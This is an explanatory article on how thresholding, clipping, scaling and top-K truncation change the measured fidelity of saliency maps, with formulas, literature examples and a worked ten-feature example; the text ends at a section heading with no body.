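# How thresholding and normalisation affect the measured fidelity of saliency maps

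## Saliency maps, fidelity scores and the steps between them

A saliency map scores how important each feature of an input is to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the map looks like a picture laid over the original, bright where the pixels mattered to the class "dog" and dark where they did not. For a text model, the features are words, and for a model of loan applications, they are columns such as income or length of credit history. Saliency maps are also called attribution maps or heatmaps. Some authors use "saliency map" only for gradient maps, so Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) avoided the term in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*.

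A fidelity score measures how well a saliency map agrees with what the model does. Researchers often alter the map before scoring it. They merge colour channels, drop minus signs, cut off extreme values, rescale everything to run from 0 to 1, or keep only the K highest values. Each of these choices can change the measured fidelity, and some can change which of two methods scores higher.

### Two ways to compute a map

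The plain gradient is the oldest method for deep image classifiers still in wide use. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score:

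wᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Here f(x) is the model's score for the class on input x, and xᵢ is the i-th feature. A large derivative for a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives, so the method needs very little computation.

A derivative describes a model's behaviour only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so it can be a badly misleading measure of a feature's importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit even though it is the model's only feature.

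Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ (often a black image) to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable case, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and the feature's score is 2 × ½ = 1. For any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

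### No true map to check against

We can't judge a saliency map for an ordinary trained network by comparing it with the correct one, because nobody has the correct one. This is partly a practical problem, since the network combines features in non-linear ways that are hard to separate. It is also a problem of principle, because there is no single answer to how much a feature matters until someone chooses what to compare the input with.

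*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how the choice of reference changes an attribution, using a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁ · x₂, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature ½ from the reference (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 from the reference (1, 0). Neither result contains a mistake. Two methods can also disagree when they use the same reference. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

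Some researchers have tried to build cases with a known answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) generated images by rule so they would know which pixels had to matter. This approach confined them to very simple models, and the results did not carry over to realistic ones. In another protocol, which Sarpong and Commey credit to Bastings and colleagues, researchers plant a giveaway word in the training text, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the map ranks that word near the top. This is a real but partial test, because it establishes how the planted word should score but not how the other words should.

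Without a true map to compare against, Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on measurement and chose methods by their mathematical properties. They reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated errors caused by the test's unnatural inputs from errors in the model or the method. Tomsett and colleagues responded to this approach by pointing out that a map that gives every pixel the same score satisfies several of the proposed axioms but is useless. Both points seem right. Errors in fidelity measurements are hard to trace, but axioms are too weak to show that a particular map suits a particular network, so researchers continue to measure fidelity.

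### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is the agreement between a saliency map and how the model actually uses its input. Many papers call this "faithfulness", and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) treat the two words as synonyms in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) instead say that fidelity metrics measure faithfulness, but this difference in wording does not affect the scores.

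Plausibility, unlike fidelity, is how convincing the map is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated the two and warned against confusing them. They argued that an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome when it has legal consequences.

A saliency map can be faithful to the classifier without looking plausible, and vice versa. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues recount the case of a classifier whose builders deliberately trained it on wolves in snow and huskies without snow. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, the map highlighted the snowy background. Snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf, but the map correctly showed what the classifier had relied on. An example of the reverse is the edge detector that Tomsett and colleagues included among the methods they compared. It traces outlines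 in the image without using the network at all, yet its output looks much like the maps of several genuine methods.

So a map need not cover the object in the picture. The evidence may be in the background, or it may be something missing. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the absence of strokes on the left of a handwritten 3 distinguishes it from an 8. Scores that compare a map with a box drawn by a person therefore measure plausibility, at least in part.

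### What the scores compute

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies, each with its own assumptions. All the fidelity scores below are computed by changing the input and measuring the effect on the output. In the formulas, φᵢ is the map's score for feature i.

A masking score is the model's output on the input multiplied by the map: f(m ⊙ x), where m is the map on a scale from 0 to 1 and ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication. Higher scores are better. Multiplying a pixel by 0 turns it black, but a more general form blends in a replacement value x′ instead: m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x′. A map with intermediate values is a soft mask. If the map contains only zeros and ones, the masking score is closely related to sufficiency, which measures how far a text model's output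 falls when only the selected words remain.

A perturbation curve plots the output against the number of features removed, in the order the map gives. Samek and colleagues condensed the curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], averaged over all images

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals and L is the number of removal steps. They removed the most relevant regions first, so that a good map makes the output drop fast and AOPC is large. "Removal" here meant overwriting a 9 × 9 block of pixels with random values, and 100 such blocks amounted to 15.7% of the image. Later work also ran the procedure with the least relevant features first. The output should then hardly move, and a small AOPC is the good result.

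Deletion is the area under the curve for most-relevant-first removal, so lower values are better. On a single input, with the same steps and replacement value, AOPC is f(x) minus the average height of this curve, and the two measures rank maps identically. Insertion starts from an input with everything removed and restores features from the highest-scoring down, so a larger area under its curve is better. Implementations vary. Nielsen and colleagues, for example, used steps of 5% of the pixels, stopped at 45%, and plotted the model's accuracy over 5,000 images instead of its score for one class.

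Correlation scores compare the map with the measured effects of perturbing the input. One version perturbs each feature separately and computes the Pearson correlation between φᵢ and the fall in output across features. Another draws random subsets of features of a fixed size and correlates the sum of φᵢ over each subset with the fall in output when the whole subset is removed.

Infidelity treats the map as a set of predictions. For a random perturbation I that turns x into x − I, the map implies an output change of Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ, and infidelity is the mean squared gap between this and the change observed:

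INFD = E[(Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Low values are good.

Sensitivity is the amount by which a map changes when the input changes slightly. It is usually defined as the largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x. It is not a fidelity score because, as Nielsen and colleagues note, a stable map may still not show which pixels matter to the model. A map that gave every pixel of every image the same score would have a sensitivity of 0. The word has two other, unrelated uses. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the name to an axiom, and "sensitivity analysis" often means the plain gradient.

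These scores can contradict each other for reasons other than noise. Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness (the fall in output when the selected features are removed) can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations. They attribute this to ambiguity about what a list of importance scores implies about the model. One can read the list as predicting the sizes of output changes, ranking the features, or selecting a set of them. Infidelity tests the predictions, AOPC tests the ranking, and sufficiency tests the selected set. A processing step applied to a map before scoring may therefore preserve the ranking but make the predictions inaccurate.

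### From raw map to score

Normalisation is any processing that puts a raw map on a common scale or into a common form before someone displays or scores it. The usual steps, in the usual order, are these:

| Step | Common choices |
|---|---|
| Raw map | One signed number per feature, and per colour channel in an image |
| Merging of colour channels | Largest magnitude, root of the summed squares, or plain sum |
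| Sign | Keep it, take absolute values, or set negative scores to 0 |
| Clipping | Replace values beyond a limit, often a percentile, by that limit |
| Scaling | Min-max scaling, (φᵢ − min)/(max − min), or division by the largest absolute value |
| Truncation | Keep the K highest scores, at their own values or as 1, or keep all scores above a value threshold such as half the maximum |
| Score | Type of score, replacement value, size and number of steps |

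Few studies take every step, and one operation can combine two steps. For example, Simonyan and colleagues gave each pixel the largest magnitude among its three channel derivatives, which merges the channels and discards the sign.

The rule for merging channels can also differ between methods inside one comparison. Samek and colleagues used a norm for gradient maps and for deconvolution maps (the output of a related backward pass), which loses the sign. For layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output score backwards through the network, they summed the channels and kept evidence against the class as negative values. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of its merging rule.

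Readers can also easily mistake a step taken for display for one taken before scoring. Tomsett and colleagues stated that they divided each map by its largest absolute value to draw their figures. When a paper shows rescaled maps without describing the scored ones, readers can't tell whether those were rescaled too.

### A ten-feature example

A small artificial model makes the effect of each step easy to follow by hand. It has ten features, each with a fixed contribution, and its output is the sum of the contributions of the features left in the input. Multiplying a feature by a number m multiplies its contribution by m, so multiplying by 0 removes the feature and multiplying by 0.5 halves its contribution.

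| Feature | Contribution | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The contribution column is the true map for this model, something a trained network does not have. The model's features do not interact, so there is no dispute over how to split a product or a minimum between them, and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference would return the contributions exactly. Maps A and B represent the raw output of two imperfect methods. Both have a single channel and only positive scores, so the chain starts at clipping for them.

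## What each normalisation step does to a map

Normalisation steps differ in which information they destroy in a raw saliency map. The raw map contains the order of the features, the ratios between their scores, and the signs that separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A score of 0 can mean that the feature made no difference. The total can also be meaningful, because methods such as integrated gradients produce scores that add up to a change in the model's output.

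| Step | Formula | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | abs(φᵢ) | Size of each score, zero point | Sign, total, and the order if some scores are negative |
| Dropping negatives | max(φᵢ, 0) | Order and ratios of the positive scores | All differences among negative scores, total |
| Clipping at a limit u | min(φᵢ, u) | Every score below u | Order and ratios above u, total |
| Min-max scaling | (φᵢ − min)/(max − min) | Order, relative size of the gaps | Ratios, sign, zero point, total |
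| Maximum-absolute scaling | φᵢ / max abs(φⱼ) | Order, ratios, sign, zero point | Total |
| Sum scaling | φᵢ / Σφⱼ | Order, ratios, sign and zero point, if the sum is positive | Original total (the new one is 1) |
| Top-K, values kept | φᵢ for the K highest, 0 for the rest | Order and ratios of the K highest | All differences among the rest, total |
| Top-K, binary | 1 for the K highest, 0 for the rest | Membership of the top K | Everything else |

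### Merging colour channels

Most methods give a colour image three scores per pixel, but every later step needs a single score. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier et al., 2024) lists four ways to merge them: the mean, the largest score, the largest magnitude, and the root mean square. The choice can change which of two pixels ranks higher. For example, if one pixel has channel scores 3, −3 and 0 and another has 1, 1 and 1, the mean ranks the second pixel higher, 1 to 0. The other three rank the first higher, by 3 to 1 for the largest score and the largest magnitude, and by 2.45 to 1 for the root mean square. The largest magnitude and the root mean square also discard the sign.

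Adding a pixel's scores across colour channels suits methods whose scores are shares of the output. Samek and colleagues noted that for layer-wise relevance propagation, this sum is the pixel's total relevance, so no norm is needed. Plain gradients are not shares of the output, and adding them can hide a pixel's influence. For example, a red derivative of 3 and a green derivative of −3 add to zero, even though the pixel can influence the output strongly.

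*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark built on computer-generated scenes, reported no consensus on how to merge channels, so it tried ten rules and published the highest score for each method and metric. This prevents an unlucky choice of rule from lowering a method's score. But because each published score is the best of ten on the same data, it isn't comparable with a score from a study that fixed one rule in advance.

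### Absolute values or positive scores only

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, give an example in which the two ways of removing minus signs rank features differently. Their model is f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b, and the input is (3, 2, 1, 0), so the features contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. With absolute values, a₃ ranks first. If negatives are set to 0 instead, a₂ ranks first and a₃ ties for last with a₄, which contributed nothing. Kim, Koo and colleagues preferred to rank by signed contribution, because a classifier picks the class with the largest score and a₃ lowers that score. Someone who wants to know which features had the most effect in either direction would prefer absolute values.

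Taking absolute values can also hide a method's mistakes. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a network with weights set by hand to count the pixels of each colour and name the most common one. The researchers therefore knew which pixels supported the answer and which counted against it. DeepSHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values for deep networks, highlighted the correct pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative ones, even when they were neighbours of similar colour. An absolute-value step discards the signs, so this error no longer shows in the map.

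Researchers choose between the two steps for different reasons. *Immersive Explainability* (2025), which studied a robot that navigates by laser range-finder, took absolute values because its authors considered magnitude far more important than sign. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) set negatives to 0 because this predicted where people look better than the alternatives it tried that kept negative values. Better gaze prediction is little evidence of fidelity.

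The sign step also has to come before min-max scaling. Min-max scaling turns the signed scores −4, 0 and 1 into 0, 0.8 and 1, so the feature with the largest effect gets the lowest score. Taking absolute values first gives 1, 0 and 0.25. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on two kinds of image network, used this order before every metric. Its stated aim was to compare where relevance falls in each map, regardless of scale. Dividing by the largest absolute value would also have removed the differences of scale, without moving the zero point.

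### Clipping and scaling

Clipping and scaling are the first steps that alter map A from the ten-feature example.

| Feature | Map A | Min-max | Maximum-absolute | Sum | Clipped at 2.0, then min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.481 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.096 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 0.250 |
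| 6 | 1.0 | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.375 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.067 | 0.625 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.077 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.146 | 0.180 | 0.087 | 0.875 |

Feature 1 is an outlier, and it sets the scale for the rest. Min-max scaling leaves it at 1 and puts feature 2 at 0.167 and the other eight below that. Feature 3's small positive score becomes 0, as if the feature had no effect, although it contributes 0.15 to the output.

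Clipping at 2.0 before scaling spreads out the low scores, but it also makes features 1 and 2 tie at 1, so the map no longer shows which is more important. It spreads out wrong scores as much as right ones, so feature 10, which contributes only 0.01, rises from 0.146 to 0.875.

Researchers usually set the clipping limit at a percentile. In a small map, the result can depend on how the percentile is defined. The 90th percentile of map A is 2.0 if it has to be one of the ten scores, but 2.8 by linear interpolation, and clipping at 2.8 creates no tie. The definition hardly matters for images, but the choice of percentile has a large effect. Kim, Koo and colleagues clipped at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles for their figures. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) clipped at the 80th and 99th, also for display. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the first choice ties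 about 250 pixels at each end. The second sends about 40,000 pixels to 0 and ties about 500 at 1, so it is close to a top-20% truncation.

Percentile scaling does not have to create ties. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which used videos of people being assessed for depression, scaled its maps so that 98% of the scores fell within the chosen range and the other 2% fell outside it. Those outliers keep their order unless a later step clips them.

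An unusually low score distorts a map differently, by raising its background under min-max scaling. If the highest score is 1 and the background is at 0, a lowest score of −0.1 moves the background to 0.09, and a single pixel at −1 moves it to 0.5. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that this happened often in class activation maps, coarse maps computed from a network's last layer, which researchers threshold to draw a box around an object. On bird photographs, with min-max scaling, the original activation-map method scored 61.1 for box accuracy and a later method called Hide-and-Seek scored 60.6. Division by the maximum reversed the ranking, with the original at 62.4 and Hide-and-Seek at 65.4. A badly chosen threshold can't explain the reversal, since the metric uses the best one for each method. But it applies that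 threshold to every image, and min-max scaling moves the background by a different amount in each. Box accuracy is a different measure from fidelity, but the scaling distorts the map in the same way whichever is used.

Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum also removes differences in strength between images, because a faint map and a strong one both end up with a maximum of 1. Tětková and colleagues therefore divided by the 99th percentile over a whole set of maps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a concept appears in an image, compared the two approaches on images without the concept. For one of its synthetic concepts, activation was 0.0001 with bounds estimated from many images and 0.44 with per-image min-max scaling.

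Sum scaling turns a map into shares of a fixed total. It needs non-negative scores, because negative ones can reverse the order. For example, the scores 3, −2 and −2 add up to −1, so dividing by the sum gives −3, 2 and 2. A fixed total also removes the advantage of being bright everywhere, which is why *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), on face recognition, applied min-max scaling and then rescaled every map to the same sum.

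*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes min-max scaling as widely used. It suggests dividing the scores by the square root of the average squared score as an alternative that is more robust to outliers. Quantus, a software library of evaluation metrics, includes this option. This method keeps ratios, signs and the zero point but does not limit scores to a fixed range. Its robustness depends on the size of the map. In map A the divisor is 3.4, and feature 1 accounts for 87% of the sum of squares. In a map of 50,000 pixels, one such outlier would change the divisor by less than 0.1%.

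Some maps have strong positive scores and weak negative ones. Dividing the positives by the largest positive and the negatives by the size of the most negative makes both visible. This preserves the signs, zero point and order, but changes the ratio between the two sides. For example, 10, 4 and −1 become 1, 0.4 and −1. Taking absolute values after this would put the third feature level with the first and ahead of the second. Separate scaling makes sense when the two sides get separate scores, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Recall in those tests adds up the magnitudes of the scores on the relevant pixels. If the negatives are ten times weaker than the positives and share a scale with them, recall for the negatives cannot exceed 0.1, even if every pixel is correct.

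The most drastic kind of rescaling keeps only the order of the scores. To average maps from different methods, Tětková and colleagues first transformed each map so that its scores followed the same normal distribution. This makes the scales compatible, but the gap between two features then depends only on their ranks. The top two features of map A, originally 8.0 apart, would end up the same distance apart even if feature 1 had scored 2.1.

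### Value thresholds

A value threshold keeps every feature that scores above some level, so the number of kept features varies from map to map. The level can be fixed, as in *Saliency-Bench* (2023), or depend on the map. Common map-dependent levels are a share of the maximum, the mean, and the mean plus one standard deviation. *Visual Saliency Based on Multiscale Deep Features* (2015), a paper on finding the objects in a picture that draw a viewer's attention, used twice the mean.

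Otsu's method, from 1979, looks for a natural division in the scores. It tries every possible threshold t and picks the one that maximises

w₁(t) · w₂(t) · (μ₁(t) − μ₂(t))²

where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of features below and above t, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean scores of the two groups. This is equivalent to making the scores within each group as similar as possible. *The role of visual saliency in the automation of seismic interpretation* (2018) used it to turn a saliency map of underground salt domes into a binary one.

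Here is how many features each rule keeps, if a feature must score strictly above the threshold:

| Rule | Map A | Map A clipped at 2.0 | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the maximum | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the mean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Otsu's method | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Top-2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the raw map A, every value threshold keeps only feature 1, because the outlier raises the maximum, the mean and the standard deviation. After clipping, the same thresholds keep between zero and six features. A threshold of twice the mean also keeps no features in map B, where it equals 5.5 and the highest score is 5.0.

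Scaling can also change which features a threshold keeps. A threshold at half the maximum keeps six features of the clipped map A, but only five after min-max scaling moves the zero point. Otsu's method, the mean, and the mean plus one standard deviation keep the same features after scaling because their thresholds move with the scores.

Otsu's method assumes that the scores form two clusters, as *Noise-robust detection and tracking of salt domes in postmigrated volumes* (2018) points out. Neither example map fits this assumption well. In map A the upper "cluster" is a single feature, and map B's scores are evenly spaced, so the method splits them in half. Three clusters are also a problem. *Segment What It Can Draw* (2026) describes maps of skin lesions with one level for the lesion, a lower one for spill-over around it, and a third for the background. If the lesion is small, a single threshold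 may group the spill-over with it. The remedy is a three-class version of Otsu's method that keeps only the top level if the gap between the two thresholds is large relative to the spread of the map's scores. Otherwise, it uses the usual two classes.

A map may be processed further after thresholding and before comparison. Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability in AI-Based Applications*, made their maps binary, then filled in the gaps between scattered pixels only in maps from gradient-based methods, to bring their level of detail closer to that of methods that score whole patches. The kept area of a gradient map then depends on the filling as well as on the threshold.

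### Top-K truncation and ties

Top-K truncation instead keeps a fixed number of features, K. For map A, top-2 keeps features 1 and 2, the same two that clipping tied at the top. One version leaves their values at 10.0 and 2.0, while the binary version sets both to 1, so the map shows only which features were kept.

A fixed area makes maps easier to compare, since no method can benefit from marking more pixels than another. But the rule marks K features even where few matter. A top-10% map of a 224 × 224 image contains about 5,000 pixels, whether the evidence covers 500 or 20,000. The right area can vary considerably between images. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026), the researchers searched for the percentile cut that best matched the true outline of the tumour in each brain scan. The best cut ranged from the 71st percentile to the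 96th, so the best area ranged from 29% of the image down to 4%.

The same difficulty arises with text. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that too low a K leaves out important words, while too high a K adds unimportant ones and artificially raises the agreement between methods. It lets K vary by keeping only words that score higher than both neighbours and above the text's mean. A rule like this does not always select the highest-scoring words. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) shows a sentence in which such a rule selected two words that a fixed K had missed, because their scores were low overall but higher than those of the neighbouring words. It also drops a high-scoring word if a neighbour scores even higher.

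Some rules called top-K are actually value thresholds. *ADAG* (2026), a paper on describing the internal features of language models, tested a rule that uses the K-th highest score in the whole dataset as the cutoff for every text. A text may then have many highlighted words or none.

Ties at the K-th place make top-K truncation ambiguous. Top-1 truncation of map A keeps feature 1, but clipping at 2.0 first gives features 1 and 2 the same score, so truncation could keep either. A program that sorts the scores will often keep whichever comes first in the list, so reordering the columns of a table could change the result. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* defines the top K with each score strictly greater than the next, which leaves ties undefined.

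Top-K truncation often has to choose arbitrarily among tied zeros, because dropping negatives can leave a map with fewer than K non-zero scores. Suppose three features have positive scores, all the others have 0, and K is 5. If the truncation keeps values, the two extra features stay at 0 and nothing changes. If it produces a binary map, they become 1, so two features that the method gave no importance count as much as the highest-scoring one. A program that keeps every score at or above the K-th highest is worse, because the K-th highest score is 0 and the program keeps the entire input. With a strict inequality, it would keep only the three positive features. Capping K at the number of positive scores avoids the arbitrary choice, but the area kept can then vary between maps.

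### Thresholding inside the method

All of these cuts act on a finished map. RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, the method that Kim, Koo and colleagues proposed, applies a threshold at every layer while it computes the map. As the gradient passes backwards through the network, each unit gets an importance score, its activation multiplied by the gradient that has reached it. The gradient continues only through units that score above a threshold τ:

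Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ if aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ · Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation of unit i in layer l, Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is the gradient arriving at it, and τ is the q-th percentile of the importance scores in that layer.

Kim, Koo and colleagues raised the percentile q step by step for several ImageNet photographs and show the results for three pictures of cabbage butterflies. At q = 0 the maps were incomprehensible. They became much clearer as q rose to 20, then hardly changed until 80. Between 80 and 90 they showed the butterfly along with nearby flowers or grass. Above 95, little remained except features such as the spots on the butterfly's wings.

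The researchers suspected that the long plateau came from ties. ReLU sets many activations to 0, so a large share of the importance scores in a layer are exactly 0, and every percentile from about 20 to 80 gives a threshold near 0. If so, raising q from 30 to 70 removes nothing. The pictures also look clearer only by visual judgement, which does not show that a higher q is more faithful.

Thresholding the finished map did not have the same effect. Kim, Koo and colleagues cut the competing methods' maps at the 95th percentile to make them about as sparse as RectGrad's at q = 98. They then trained a network on small images with the same patch of random noise covering the top left corner, so the patch could not help tell classes apart. RectGrad and one competitor, DeepLIFT, gave the patch little importance, but the other methods still gave it a noticeable amount. Kim, Koo and colleagues suggest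 this is because irrelevant gradients grow as they pass backwards from layer to layer. Some end up among the highest scores in the finished map, so a cut that keeps the highest scores keeps them too.

The same 95th-percentile cut was applied to the competing methods' maps in tests that removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in the order given by each map and then retrained the network. If the cut set all values below the 95th percentile to 0, about 95% of the pixels in each of those maps were tied, and the tie-breaking rule determined most of the removal order.

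## Which fidelity scores change under which normalisation

A normalisation step changes a fidelity score only if it alters a property of the map that the score depends on. A perturbation curve depends only on the order of the features. A Pearson correlation depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the features' scores, and infidelity depends on the scores themselves. The table shows the effects on the fidelity scores of a single map. "Ties" means that the fidelity score changes only if the step gives equal scores to features that had different ones.

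| Fidelity score | Positive factor | Min-max scaling | Curved increasing rescaling | Absolute values | Clipping | Top-K, values kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, deletion, insertion | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Ties | Ties |
| The same, removing blocks | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Sufficiency, comprehensiveness | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Ties | Same |
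| Pearson, single features or subsets of fixed size | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Pearson, subsets of varying size | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Infidelity | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Infidelity with a fitted factor | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Magnitude Aligned Scoring | Same | Changes | Changes | Same, if it orders features by size | Changes | Changes |

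Multiplying by a positive factor includes maximum-absolute scaling, and sum scaling when the sum is positive. The absolute-value column applies to maps with some negative scores. The last column assumes that the K highest scores are positive and that truncation keeps at least as many features as sufficiency or comprehensiveness selects. A fidelity score that uses the map as a soft mask would change in every column, because it multiplies the input by the map itself.

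These results apply to scores computed separately for each map. If a study pools the features of many images into a single correlation, min-max scaling can change the result, because each image gets its own scaling factor and offset.

The next table shows how large the effects can be for the two maps from the ten-feature example. AOPC is computed as all ten features are removed one by one. Correlation and infidelity both use ten perturbations, each removing a single feature.

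| Processing | AOPC, A / B | Correlation, A / B | Infidelity, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 / 0.689 | 0.73 / 0.83 | 10.8 / 8.9 |
| Maximum-absolute | 0.570 / 0.689 | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.057 / 0.251 |
| Min-max | 0.570 / 0.689 | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.056 / 0.223 |
| Sum | 0.570 / 0.689 | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.0079 / 0.0028 |
| Top-2, ties broken by position | 0.712 / 0.689 | 0.84 / 0.43 | 9.7 / 4.2 |

### Scores that use only the order

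A saliency map affects a perturbation curve only by setting the order of removals. A strictly increasing function g preserves this order, because g(φᵢ) > g(φⱼ) exactly when φᵢ > φⱼ, so the altered inputs and the model's outputs stay the same. Taking logarithms of positive scores, or replacing all the scores with their ranks, therefore does not change AOPC, deletion or insertion.

This argument fails when the procedure removes blocks of pixels and ranks each block by the sum of its scores. If one block has pixel scores 4 and 0 and another has 2.5 and 2.5, the second ranks higher, 5 to 4. Squaring every score preserves the order of the pixels, but the first block now ranks higher, 16 to 12.5. Min-max scaling still preserves the order of the blocks if they are all the same size, because it multiplies every block's sum by the same factor and shifts it by the same amount.

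Absolute values can move a feature with a strongly negative score from last place in a most-relevant-first removal to first.

Ties can reverse the ranking of two maps. Map A has a low AOPC because it ranks features 3 to 10 in reverse order of contribution. Top-2 truncation gives all eight a score of 0. A program that breaks ties by position then removes them in order from 3 to 10, which is correct only because the example lists features by contribution. Map A's AOPC rises from 0.570 to 0.712 and overtakes map B's.

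Random tie-breaking doesn't restore the original ranking of the two maps. On average it gives map A 0.641 and map B 0.570. Map A scores higher because it has the right top two features, and truncation has erased its errors and map B's good ordering further down. Clipping map A at 2.0 has a much smaller effect because it ties only features 1 and 2. AOPC is then 0.570 or 0.561, depending on which feature is ranked first.

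### Correlation with output changes

Pearson correlation does not change when a saliency map φ is rescaled to aφ + b with a > 0. Subtracting the mean removes the offset b, and the factor a cancels because it multiplies both the covariance and the standard deviation. Min-max scaling is a rescaling of this form, with a = 1/(max − min) and b = −min/(max − min).

The version that uses random subsets needs one more step. For a subset S with n features, the rescaled scores add up to

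Σᵢ∈S (aφᵢ + b) = a · Σᵢ∈S φᵢ + bn

If every subset has the same size, bn is constant and doesn't affect the correlation. If sizes vary, the offset adds or subtracts more for larger subsets, so min-max scaling changes the correlation. If each feature in the example has an even chance of being included in a subset, min-max scaling lowers map A's correlation from 0.84 to 0.81 and raises map B's from 0.92 to 0.93. The changes are small because the lowest scores in both maps are already close to 0.

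Clipping is not linear, and applying it to map A with a limit of 2.0 lowers the correlation from 0.73 to 0.24. Feature 1 produces most of the original correlation because it has both the highest score and the largest contribution. Clipping reduces its score to the level of feature 2's, so the correlation then depends mostly on the remaining features, whose scores don't match the order of their contributions well.

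Top-2 truncation instead raises map A's correlation to 0.84 and lowers map B's from 0.83 to 0.43. The maps' ranking reverses, as it did for AOPC. A study that truncates its maps before computing a correlation therefore mostly measures whether the top few features are right.

### Infidelity and the missing scale factor

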